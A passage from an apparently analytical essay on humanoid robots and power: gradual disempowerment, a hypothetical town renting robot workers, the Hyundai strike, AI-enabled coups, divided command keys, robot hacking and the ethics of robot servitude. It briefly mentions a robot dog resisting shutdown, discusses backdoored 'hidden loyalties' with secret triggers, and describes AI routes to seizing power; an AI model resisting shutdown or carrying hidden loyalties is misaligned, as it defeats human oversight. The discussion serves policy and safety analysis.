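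Counting robots is therefore a poor way to tell how close machines are to independence. Cotra would like someone to map everything that keeps today's AI systems running, from mines to power stations, and work out how many people the machines couldn't do without. She guesses tens of millions. She would repeat the estimate over time to see how fast it was falling.

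## Could people lose control while every robot obeys?

Even if robots never rebel, it matters how many people an economy needs. A government that relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers has to keep most of them reasonably content. If obedient robots did the work and the fighting, it could neglect its citizens with few consequences for itself.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

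Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the best-known version of this argument. It has five steps:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing works without them. Cafés sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone pays for their work. States need taxpayers, officials who follow the rules, and police who could refuse an order.
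2. Machines that do this work better or more cheaply remove the need for people.
3. Competition discourages anyone from holding back. A firm that has people check every decision loses customers to faster rivals, and a state that relies on human soldiers fears its neighbours.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising in favour of more automation.
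5. Each decision makes sense to whoever takes it, but together they leave people with too little influence to reverse the process.

For the first step, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources. Rulers who don't depend on taxes can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to everyone else. The comparison is useful but doesn't prove that the loss is inevitable. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though it already had strong institutions.

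The outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food, land and energy even though the world looks rich by economic measures.

The idea of losing control in this way is still vague. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it, and warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost real influence over what happens and have no realistic way to get it back.

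### A town that rents its workers

If AI existed only as software, an accountant who lost her job to it could retrain as a carer or a builder. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves a version of this in an economic model, where people keep doing part of a physical task if growth depends on it and fully automating it would take more computing power than will ever exist. They lose that protection if the available computing power is enough for machines to do all of the task.

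Imagine a town with 10,000 workers, each earning 40,000 dollars a year and paying a quarter of it in tax. A company in another country rents out robots that do the same jobs at half the cost. The care home rents them first, because it can't find night staff. Then a builder using robots underbids the other builders, and the farms follow because supermarkets buy the cheapest crops. The council rents patrol robots last, after two officers get hurt. Ten years later, robots do 8,000 of the jobs.

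| Each year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages paid to townspeople | $400 million | $80 million |
| Rent paid to the robots' owner | $0 | $160 million |
| Tax on wages | $100 million | $20 million |

The work now costs 160 million dollars less, so care, houses and food should be cheaper. But the townspeople have lost 320 million dollars in wages. If the government took half the robot rent in tax, it would raise 80 million dollars. That is just enough to replace the lost tax on wages, with nothing left for the people who lost their wages. These numbers are invented, and they leave out any new jobs. If robots also made the country several times richer, the government would have much more to share out.

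However, money would not restore the town's influence. Human carers could strike, and human officers might refuse to break up a protest by their neighbours, but the patrol robots obey whoever holds the contract. Someone could use such a fleet to seize power, but the town loses influence even if the owner only wants rent.

The council can still cancel the contract, but the night staff have retired, the new barns have no room for human workers, and someone has to lift the care home's residents out of bed tomorrow. When the company raises its rent by a fifth, the council pays. A neighbouring town that kept its human workers has higher taxes and is losing businesses, so few other towns copy it.

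### Lost skills

The council is stuck partly because nobody in town knows how to do the work any more. This kind of dependence is common and often harmless. Most city dwellers can't purify water, but they can vote for people who regulate the water company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that people often delegate decisions and keep the means to change them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is about how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to an AI system is not a problem in itself, but becomes one when it distorts a person's view of reality or leads to value judgements that are not really the person's own.

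Skills could start to disappear before the robots arrive. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in training for a job once they think machines will take it over. A nineteen-year-old who expects robots to lay bricks by the time she qualifies will train for something else. The resulting shortage of bricklayers makes robots more attractive.

The evidence for this is thin. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but don't measure it, and too few humanoids do ordinary jobs for people to have lost many skills to them. The best reason for concern is that chip workers rely on unwritten knowledge, which Timothy B. Lee sees as a reason machines still need people. If robots ran the factories for a generation, that knowledge would be in the machines, and people would know only what is in the textbooks.

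### Lost bargaining power

Workers can keep all their skills and still lose their bargaining power, because a strike achieves little if robots can do the job. A dispute at Hyundai Motor in South Korea shows the power workers have while they are still needed. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid. In January 2026 the company's union announced that "not a single robot" could enter its workplaces without an agreement, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026).

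That summer, the union went on strike for a total of 60 hours over pay, job security and robots. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal as attention turns to Kia* reports that this stopped production for 120 hours across the day and evening shifts. The industry estimated the loss at about 55,200 cars and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, or about 1.7 billion dollars.

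The tentative deal of 25 August gave the workers higher pay, bonuses and shares, and Hyundai promised to hire 500 more people. The union got much less on robots. The company agreed to share information about new technology and, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes*, to discuss employment when it introduces new businesses. Neither report mentions a veto. Hyundai still plans to use humanoids at its American plant in Georgia from 2028, and later at its other sites.

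Hyundai lost about 460 cars of production for every hour the strike stopped its lines. If robots had kept nine-tenths of production going, it would have lost 5,520 cars instead of 55,200, and the union would probably have won less. Workers who want a say over robots therefore have a reason to bargain before the robots can replace them.

### From no income to no food

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how people could go from being economically irrelevant to being in physical danger. Omnicide is the killing of all or nearly all humans. Their taxonomy sorts such events by who intends them: states, other institutions, individuals, AI systems or nobody. The robot labour scenario is their example of an omnicide that nobody intends:

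- In 2026 language models take over much business correspondence.
- From 2027 humanoids become common as assistants and make up perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities.
- By 2028 or 2029 many people regard robots as friends and argue about whether they are sentient. Some places eventually give them legal rights, and politicians all but promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend.
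- In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, with their own unions. They soon do nearly all paid work and become most of the world's consumers. People also become a minority of voters.
- In more and more regions, farmland then earns more under solar panels for machines than under crops. Food runs short and pollution that doesn't affect machines increases. Machines kill the people who protest violently, and most of the rest starve.

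The timetable is already implausible. In a city of ten million people, 2 per cent would be about 200,000 humanoids, more than twice the likely worldwide total at the end of 2026. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as a possibility to avoid, so its dates matter less than the mechanism it describes.

The crucial step is the competition for land. Say a field earns 1,000 dollars a year from wheat and would earn 3,000 from solar panels. The farmer will keep growing wheat only if people pay about three times as much for it. People with good incomes could pay that, but people with no wages, savings or state support could not. This competition would happen even if the farmer wished no one harm and every robot obeyed its owner.

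The rest of the scenario is less relevant to obedient robots. By 2030 the robots own themselves and vote, so they are no longer subordinate, and those that kill protesters are plainly dangerous. Starvation on this scale also requires people to lose their political power as well as their wages, because a government that still answered to them could protect farmland or give everyone money for food.

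Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand the Earth over to AI and die out as a result. Critch didn't derive the figure from data, and some people who take the argument seriously think the risk is much lower.

### Would wages collapse?

Economic models give different answers because they make different assumptions about what will be left for people to do. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) assumes that AI eventually replaces every human task. It follows almost directly that human labour no longer contributes to output, wages fall to zero, and economic power passes to the owners of the machines.

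*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines an economy that approaches full automation without reaching it. Total labour income can persist if people become productive enough at the remaining tasks, or if enough capital builds up, to offset the lost work. For example, if the number of human tasks halves every year while the pay for each one doubles, total labour income stays the same. If the pay rises by only half, labour income falls by a quarter every year.

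Wages can also rise while workers' share of national income shrinks. For example, if output per worker doubled while that share fell from 60 to 50 per cent, average pay would rise by two-thirds. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share in the United States fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. It estimates that more automation would lower the share further but raise average wages, although inequality might grow and pay might fall in some industries.

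These results give good reason to doubt that automation must make workers poorer straight away, but they don't rule out a later collapse in wages. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow for a while, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising pay is therefore not a reliable sign of safety, and it doesn't guarantee influence either. Workers who earned $100 billion in a $1 trillion economy would be better off than workers who earned $60 billion in a $100 billion economy, but employers and governments would depend on them much less.

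### Owners, taxes and voters

Robots don't need wages, so the income from their work would go to whoever owns them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, argues that the owners would be people, who could have AI systems invest for them. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. The essay also argues that it is hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could lose power if their machines were aligned. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement.

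The essay therefore predicts that a small group will hold extreme power. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that letting aligned AI make decisions could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But it offers little comfort to the town's residents, who own no robots and live far from the people who do. A small group of owners could still take good care of everyone else, but everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

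Savings and legal rights would help people who have them, as long as the state enforced them. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but if nobody would pay for her work, she could be left with nothing. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners who were rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs, which suggests that starting out rich may not be enough.

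Redistribution would solve the income problem but create a political one. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state that pays everyone's living from taxes on machines no longer depends on its citizens, while they depend on it completely. Voters could still remove the government, and in a healthy democracy that might be enough. But if the government ignored the election result, they would have fewer ways to resist, because they would have no work or taxes to withhold and robots would staff the police.

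Formal authority can also remain after real power is gone. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, who has little say over how the money is spent. This shows that people could remain in charge of machines in name only. The example is weaker evidence that people would lose power without noticing, since English kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also presents the strongest case it can against its own conclusion. In a world with about twenty leading AI companies, people might come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. They might also decide it is fine for the systems to spend some resources on their own goals. People who objected would use AI less and gradually become poorer than the rest. The essay describes this scenario as more convincing than expected, but the scenario requires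 AI systems that are somewhat misaligned, even if they never seek power.

### Resistance

People might also fight back long before they lost everything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Societies interpret what is happening to them, argue about it and organise, and some of their responses slow or redirect a technology. He expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious conflict, perhaps before the AI does much.

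The Hyundai dispute supports his view. The union objected two years before the first humanoids were due at the Georgia plant, and it stopped production at home. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the related point that a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and use AI to help solve it. But that time helps only if people use it while they still have some leverage, and the union, which had plenty, settled for talks about robots.

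Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and limiting what AI systems may own. They regard these measures as stopgaps, since each one gives up some economic value and countries that refuse to adopt it could pull ahead. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process altogether.

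### Signs to watch for

If machines were displacing people, the labour share should keep falling, pay should lag behind productivity, laid-off workers should struggle to find new jobs, and strikes should cost employers less. The readings so far are mixed:

| Indicator | Reading in 2026 | Does it fit displacement? |
|---|---|---|
| US labour share of business output | 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes, but it has been falling for decades |
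| US pay and productivity | Over a year, real hourly pay rose 1.0% and output per hour rose 2.1% | Yes, weakly |
| US layoffs | 1.6 million in September, little changed | No |
| Cost of a strike at Hyundai | About 55,200 cars | No |
| Work done by humanoids | 18% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to factories and warehouses | Too early to tell |

The American figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026, unit labour costs decline* (2026). Their labour share covers businesses outside farming, so it isn't directly comparable with the national figures for 1987 and 2019. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently.

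Haver Analytics (2026) adjusts the labour share for certain taxes and finds that it fell from 69 to 61 per cent between 2000 and 2022. Haver found no sign in data up to the first quarter of 2026 that AI was pushing it down further, as many people expect. The official index (2017 = 100) was also flat over the months before, at 95.3 in the third quarter of 2025 and 95.5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it then fell to 93.7 by the third quarter, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). That is a sharp drop, but two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and the official figures are often revised. Humanoids can't have caused much of it, because so few of them do ordinary jobs.

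The labour share is also a poor measure of who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues want to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, how complex laws have become, and how far courts and security forces rely on AI. Most of these measures still have to be developed. A town that rents its robot workers could start with a simpler one by estimating each year how long it would take to get its care home, farms and police running without them.

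## Who would command obedient robots?

The patrol robots in the town that rents its workers obey whoever holds the contract, whether he tells them to keep order or to lock the council out of the town hall. Better engineering would not prevent this. A robot that never resists its off switch and has no goals of its own carries out a bad order as reliably as a good one, so the danger lies with whoever gives the orders.

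### Musk's "robot army"

In a call with Tesla's investors on 22 October 2025, Elon Musk ended his answer to a shareholder's question about the difficulties of bringing the Optimus robot to market by talking about his pay. According to Electrek (2025), his biggest concern was that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then lose his position. He wanted to know whether he would have "at least a strong influence over that robot army", and added that he did not mean control.

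On 6 November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a trillion-dollar pay plan for Elon Musk. The plan depended partly on sales of Optimus robots and could raise his stake in the company from 13 to nearly 29 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise large investors on how to vote, had recommended rejecting it, and Musk had called them "corporate terrorists".

Musk may have meant "army" harmlessly, as a lively word for a large workforce, and Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted shareholders to remain able to dismiss him "if I go insane". Electrek, more worried, thought he had let slip a wish to control the robots and tried to soften it mid-sentence.

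The benign reading fits Musk's words better, since he was talking about votes and dismissal. But dismissing a chief executive takes time, while an order to a fleet of robots takes seconds. The size of Musk's stake affects how easily shareholders can remove him, but it doesn't determine who at Tesla may send an instruction to a million machines, or who could stop it.

### Why rulers need people who can refuse

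Nobody can seize a country alone, because a plotter needs soldiers to occupy the buildings and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. Such refusals are an unreliable check, since soldiers have also fired on many crowds. But a plotter still has to plan for them, and each person he recruits may give him away.

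Suppose each recruit to a plot has a 2 per cent chance of informing the authorities. A plot that needs 50 people stays secret with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the probability is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought made the general argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discussed at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They are writing about future AI that outperforms human experts in most fields. They describe three ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could use it to take power:

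- A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with machines that answer only to him. He can do this openly, since each step looks like modernisation and may save soldiers' lives.
- Someone at an AI company gives its systems a hidden loyalty. The systems pass their tests, the army installs them in its robots, and they later act for the person who built in the loyalty.
- A few people in a company or government keep the most capable systems to themselves. They use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until nobody can stop them.

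Hidden loyalties are the hardest to guard against because the robot behaves normally until something triggers them. If the trigger is a secret phrase and there are a billion plausible phrases, inspectors who try a million at random have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. They would do better to examine how the company trained the system and who had access to it. A hidden loyalty could also spread to later systems, because companies use existing AI systems to help build new ones.

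Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI companies forbid their systems to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent parties. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI and buy military systems from more than one supplier. No single official should command enough of these military systems to stage a coup.

Many of these safeguards would bind the people who have to adopt them. A president already planning to replace the army with loyal machines will not sign a rule against it. The rules have a better chance if governments adopt them before anyone knows who would gain from breaking them.

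A successful plotter would also be at risk from the machines. He would have got rid of the people who might have kept them in check, so he would have little help if the machines' goals turned out to conflict with his.

### Five parties and one front door

Even a single household robot has several possible commanders, who act at very different speeds.

| Party | How it directs the robot | How quickly |
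|---|---|---|
| User | Speaks to it | Seconds |
| Owner | Sets permissions, switches it off | Minutes |
| Manufacturer | Sends software updates | Overnight |
| Model developer | Retrains the foundation model or withdraws it | Days to months |
| State | Passes laws, issues court orders, puts pressure on the others | Hours to years |

Suppose the old man's grandson comes to the house one night after the police break up a protest. Two officers without a warrant knock and tell the robot to open the door. The old man tells it to keep the door shut. His daughter, who owns the robot, calls and tells it to let the officers in because she is afraid they will break the door down. In its latest update, the manufacturer instructed its robots to help any officer with a badge, but the developer of the robot's AI model trained it to ask for a warrant before helping anyone search a home.

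The robot keeps the door shut if its user ranks highest, and opens it if its owner or manufacturer does. Ranking the state highest doesn't settle what the robot should do, because the police want the door open but the law may require them to get a warrant first.

A better rule would divide authority by subject. The old man would decide who enters his home unless a court had ordered otherwise, his daughter would manage the robot's settings, and the manufacturer would repair faults. Officers would need a warrant that the robot could check electronically with the court. Briggs and Scheutz's robots already worked partly this way, since their duty to obey depended on who gave the order.

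But this rule lasts only until somebody changes the software. If the government pressures the manufacturer, an overnight update can make this robot and a million others open their doors the next day. Although the old man talks to the robot all day, he probably wouldn't notice the change until the police came back.

### Humanoids in armies and police forces

No army is close to having a humanoid force that could carry out a coup. In February 2026 the American start-up Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine, mainly to test them in reconnaissance, according to Infostart's *Már az ukrán hadszíntéren vannak a humanoid robotok* (2026). Other kinds of ground robot carried out more than 7,000 missions there in January alone. Infostart put Foundation's research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force at $24 million. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann,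 September 2026) described a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers, which may be the same money.

Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, argues that armies have designed their vehicles, tools and weapons for the human body, so a humanoid could ride in a Humvee and fire an ordinary rifle. He told CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that people find such a machine frightening until they consider that the alternative is "someone's son or daughter". He said the most enthusiasm so far has been for robots that maintain aircraft. His moral argument is serious, but a government whose soldiers never die has one less reason to avoid a war.

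The US Army has run a contest for military humanoids, with roles ranging from reconnaissance and clearing obstacles to attack and defence in cities. But Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, considers mass-produced Terminators "a long way off".

Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and company documents to find out what China's military is planning, and Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Trung Quốc phát triển robot hình người trong quân sự* recounts its findings. In August 2025, researchers at a Chinese military university described a force of six combat robots, some of them humanoid, helping soldiers storm a building. They expected such robots in five to ten years. According to the Indian broadcaster Zee News, the study did not cover how the robots would treat civilians or people trying to surrender. The state arms maker Norinco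 says its Fuxi humanoid can stand guard and patrol, and that a person can control it remotely. Reuters found no evidence of armed humanoids in any active Chinese unit.

The Chinese army's newspaper expects command of military humanoid robots to progress from remote control to partial and then full autonomy. That change matters more for coups than the robots' weapons do. A thousand remotely controlled robots need many operators, any of whom can refuse to steer one into a parliament. If the robots are fully autonomous, one officer can give the order to all of them.

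The robots probably won't have legs. In *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, Parakilas (2026) argues from the war in Ukraine that wheeled machines still do better than humanoids on cost, endurance and survival. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, agrees for scouting and supply but thinks arms and legs are useful inside buildings, tunnels and vehicles. A coup takes place largely inside buildings. Armed wheeled machines could surround a ministry but couldn't easily climb its stairs. Replacing the officials inside depends more on software than on robot bodies.

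Police robots matter just as much to the argument, because it is usually police officers who have to decide whether to break up a protest. Humanoid police robots have so far done little more than walk beside officers and direct traffic in a few Chinese cities.

### Robots made abroad

A government may also worry that another government could command the robots on its streets. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them, stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the security agencies behind the decision, which feared that hostile actors could spy through such robots or "remotely commandeer" them.

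There is evidence that outsiders can break into robots. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) describes several cases that the agencies cited. Researchers took full control of four models made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its G1 and H1 humanoids, through flaws in their Bluetooth connection. The attack could spread to other robots nearby. Another flaw let anyone with the right digital key control a Unitree robot dog through a cloud service. In a third case, one person accessed the cameras and microphones of thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*.

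None of this shows that the Chinese government has ever taken control of a robot. Anyone who finds flaws like these can use them to get in, and American products have security flaws too. Liu (2026), in *China’s humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*, reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. The accusation has some merit, since even Policy Gradients, an American newsletter that welcomes the ban, says it will also work as industrial policy.

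The ban still allows shops to sell models that the FCC has already approved, and owners to keep the robots they have. Federal agencies can still buy foreign robots, although the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by adversaries such as China, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2026). Manufacturers can keep sending security and compatibility updates to approved robots until at least January 2029.

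These updates are the main way a manufacturer could take command of a robot it has already sold. But blocking them would leave known flaws for others to exploit. The FCC chose to allow manufacturers access while keeping strangers out. That is reasonable for robot vacuum cleaners, but more worrying for a machine that can open doors.

Most other countries have fewer options, because Chinese companies make almost all the humanoids on the market. A country that makes none of its own could buy American robots instead, but that would only change which foreign government could put pressure on the manufacturer.

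### Robots that put the law first

One answer is to make robots obey the law before they obey their owners. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, meaning systems that do computer work as well as human experts, but the proposal applies to robots too. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe called the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that are perfectly loyal and willing to break the law for the person they serve.

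The proposal borrows from the law on human employees and representatives. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this law assumes people acting for others must still obey the law themselves. A driver whose employer tells him to drive into a crowd is guilty if he obeys. Fear of prison gives him a reason to refuse, but a robot has no such fear, so its designers would have to build in the refusal.

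If this worked, the old man's robot would wait for a warrant, and a robot soldier would refuse to arrest the members of parliament. It might even refuse more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old human soldier with an officer shouting at him.

However, laws don't always fit machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offences depend on intent, which is hard to apply to an AI system. Some acts are also harmless when one person does them but harmful when many capable machines do. For example, a man may stand on the pavement outside a polling station, but ten thousand robots standing there might frighten voters away.

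A more serious objection is that rulers can change the law. Someone who controls the courts and the legislature can make his orders legal before giving them. In a constitutional crisis, two people may each claim to be the lawful president, and a robot that follows the law has to choose between them.

A robot that can refuse unlawful orders is less subordinate, at least to the person giving them. If it only refuses and stands still, people in general keep final control, because a court can rule on the order and the owner can still switch the robot off. They would lose that control if the robot enforced the law itself, or resisted being switched off because it judged the person at the switch to be a criminal. Designers who want lawful robots that stay subordinate should therefore let them refuse but not intervene.

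Even this leaves a conflict between lawfulness and corrigibility. Suppose a general's robots refuse to march on the capital, and he sends them an update to stop them refusing. If they accept it, their respect for the law has protected nobody, but if they reject it, people can no longer correct them, even when they have misunderstood the law. The robots' dispositions can't resolve this conflict, so the safeguard has to be that the general can't send the update alone.

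### Dividing the command

Suppose five parties each hold a digital key to a robot fleet's software: the manufacturer, the model developer, a court, a parliamentary auditor and an association of owners. Each has a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot, and a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach when the fleet urgently needs a repair. The chances that a plot succeeds or a repair is blocked depend on how many keys an update requires.

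| Keys required | Chance that plotters have enough keys | Chance that an urgent repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five keys is much safer than giving one party the only key, which would make both risks 10 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the five keyholders act independently. If one president appointed the judge and the auditor and could threaten the two companies, he might control four of the five keys. An army would also object that it can't collect approvals during a missile attack. It might accept a compromise in which commanders can give ordinary orders alone, but need several keys to change the robots' rules or send them into the country's own capital.

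Buying robots from several suppliers also divides command, since a hidden loyalty in one company's machines would not affect the rest. Domin has a similar plan in *R.U.R.* to make different robots in every country, though he wants to keep the robots from uniting rather than keep their commanders from seizing power. The risk of dividing command is that a plotter who controls only half of an army's robots may fight the other half, and a failed coup could become a civil war.

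### Public logs and limits on fleets

Manufacturers could also be required to publish every software update in a log that nobody can alter afterwards. The old man's orders for tea would stay private, but outsiders could check that his robot was running the version auditors had inspected, and journalists could find an instruction to help any officer with a badge. Logs are probably the cheapest of these safeguards for household robots. They are much weaker for armies, which would keep their logs secret, and a coup might be over before anyone had read the entry. A hidden loyalty could also go unrecognised in the published software for years.

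Governments could limit how many robots one person or company can instruct, whoever owns them. A limit on ownership alone would miss a manufacturer that can still instruct its robots after selling them. If Tesla sold a million Optimus robots to a million households, no customer would own more than one, but Tesla could still send all of them the same update.

Such a limit would have drawbacks. Twenty small manufacturers would each have less training data and fewer engineers to fix security flaws than one large manufacturer, and companies in countries without a limit could undersell them. The largest fleet under one command might belong to the state anyway. A limit that exempted the army would leave out the fleet a plotter would most want, but few governments would limit their own army's fleet while a rival's army had no limit.

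## Would it be wrong to keep robots as servants?

Shared keys, public logs and limits on fleets protect people from whoever commands the robots. They don't protect the robots, and they don't need to if a robot is just equipment. But if a household robot had moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for their own sake, people would need to justify locking its software, wiping its memory or making it work without pay. Philosophers disagree about whether people could justify this, even if the robot loved its work.

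### Servants you own

The bluntest defence of robot servitude comes from Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. Joanna Bryson, then a roboticist at the University of Bath, didn't mean that anyone should own people. By slaves she meant "servants you own", and she made four claims:

1. Having servants is good and useful, as long as it dehumanises nobody.
2. A robot doesn't have to be a person to be a servant.
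3. People are right to own robots, and it is natural that they do.
4. Nobody should encourage owners to believe that their robots are persons.

She adds a corollary to the last claim: it would also be wrong to build robots to which people would owe personhood.

She worries mainly about what happens to people who treat robots as persons. Someone who spends his evenings comforting a robot has less time for his family and neighbours, although she accepts that a robot might do some lonely people good. Companies and armies could also blame their robots for harm they caused themselves. She argues that automation already lets firms avoid responsibility. For example, when a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi.

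Bryson thinks designers decide whether robots have feelings. A robot could report abuse and move away from the abuser without suffering, so there is no reason to make it suffer. She puts the moral duty on builders, who must make robots to which owners have no obligations. They should back up each robot's memory continuously and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody at a house fire hesitates between saving a robot and saving a person. They should also avoid the human shape where they can. She expected early household robots to support frail people, mind children and help with memory, none of which requires a humanoid.

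### Moral status by accident

This advice would avoid the problem if builders could be sure of following it. Bryson is right that robots exist only because people decide to make them, and that makers are responsible even for what a robot learns. But makers may not know what they have made. The robot dog resisted shutdown even though nobody had programmed its language model to protect itself. This shows that a robot can have dispositions its designers didn't choose, though it isn't evidence that the model felt anything.

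Builders also have no reliable test for consciousness, which many philosophers consider necessary for moral status. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes theories ranging from the view that even subatomic particles are slightly conscious to the view that only sophisticated human beings are. *AI and Consciousness* predicts that people will make thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before they know which, if any, are conscious. *AI Welfare*, a review by the research group MINT, cites estimates of at least a 4.5 per cent chance that conscious AI existed in 2025 and a 50 per cent chance that it will exist by 2050.

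Backups wouldn't solve the problem either. They might save a robot from dying in a fire, but a robot with a perfect backup could still have a miserable life.

### The robot that loves laundry

In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), the philosopher Stephen Petersen defends building the robots that Bryson wants builders to avoid. He assumes that robots could be persons and agrees that enslaving them would be wrong. But he argues that slavery means forcing someone to work against their will, so a robot designed to want, from its first moment, to do jobs people dislike would be a servant but not a slave.

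Suppose designers made a robot that found the look and smell of clean laundry intensely rewarding. It would arrive at an old man's house hoping to do his washing. Petersen points out that people have odd desires too, such as enjoying dried leaves in hot water. On his view, intelligence is the ability to adapt in pursuit of goals, whatever the goals are. He compares the robot to a retriever, which is bred to love fetching. It is not wrong to let a retriever fetch, and it may well be wrong to stop it.

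Petersen's defence of robot servants requires that nobody own the robot. If it somehow reasoned its way to no longer wanting to do laundry, it could leave, and forcing it to stay would be slavery. A family could pay for a robot's creation, much as parents pay an obstetrician, without the robot becoming their property. Turning it off permanently would raise the same questions as euthanasia. His defence therefore doesn't cover the future that robot makers imagine, in which the customer owns the robot and people decide whether it runs.

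### Eager human servants

The usual objection is that if people may engineer eager robot servants, they may also engineer eager human ones. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* has a caste of such people, the Deltas, whom the state breeds and conditions for menial work. Most readers find this repulsive. Petersen replies that it is surprisingly hard to say why it is wrong, and that the explanations either fail or don't apply to robots. He considers three traditions:

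- For Kant, what matters is autonomy, the capacity to choose one's own ends. If the servant has it, letting the servant do laundry respects its choice. If the servant lacks it, people can wrong it no more than they can wrong a washing machine.
- For Aristotle, human beings have a natural way to flourish, and engineering could take it from them. Robots have no natural way of life apart from their design.
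- For Mill, friendship and poetry are better pleasures than folding sheets. It would be wrong to turn a future philosopher into a contented launderer, but the laundry robot replaces no philosopher. Without the laundry, it wouldn't exist.

In his most important reply, to Mill, Petersen argues that anyone who thinks a simple, happy life makes the world worse would have to regret the birth of every dolphin. He admits that if adding simple, contented lives is always acceptable, it is hard to reject what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent ones. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to avoid this conclusion, so Petersen's defence depends on an unsolved problem.

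Kant warned that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. Petersen doubts that laundry robots would have this effect, partly because such a robot might look like a large laundry bin. That reason doesn't apply to humanoids. A child who grows up giving orders to a machine with a face and hands might start to treat people the same way.

### Desires that belong to someone else

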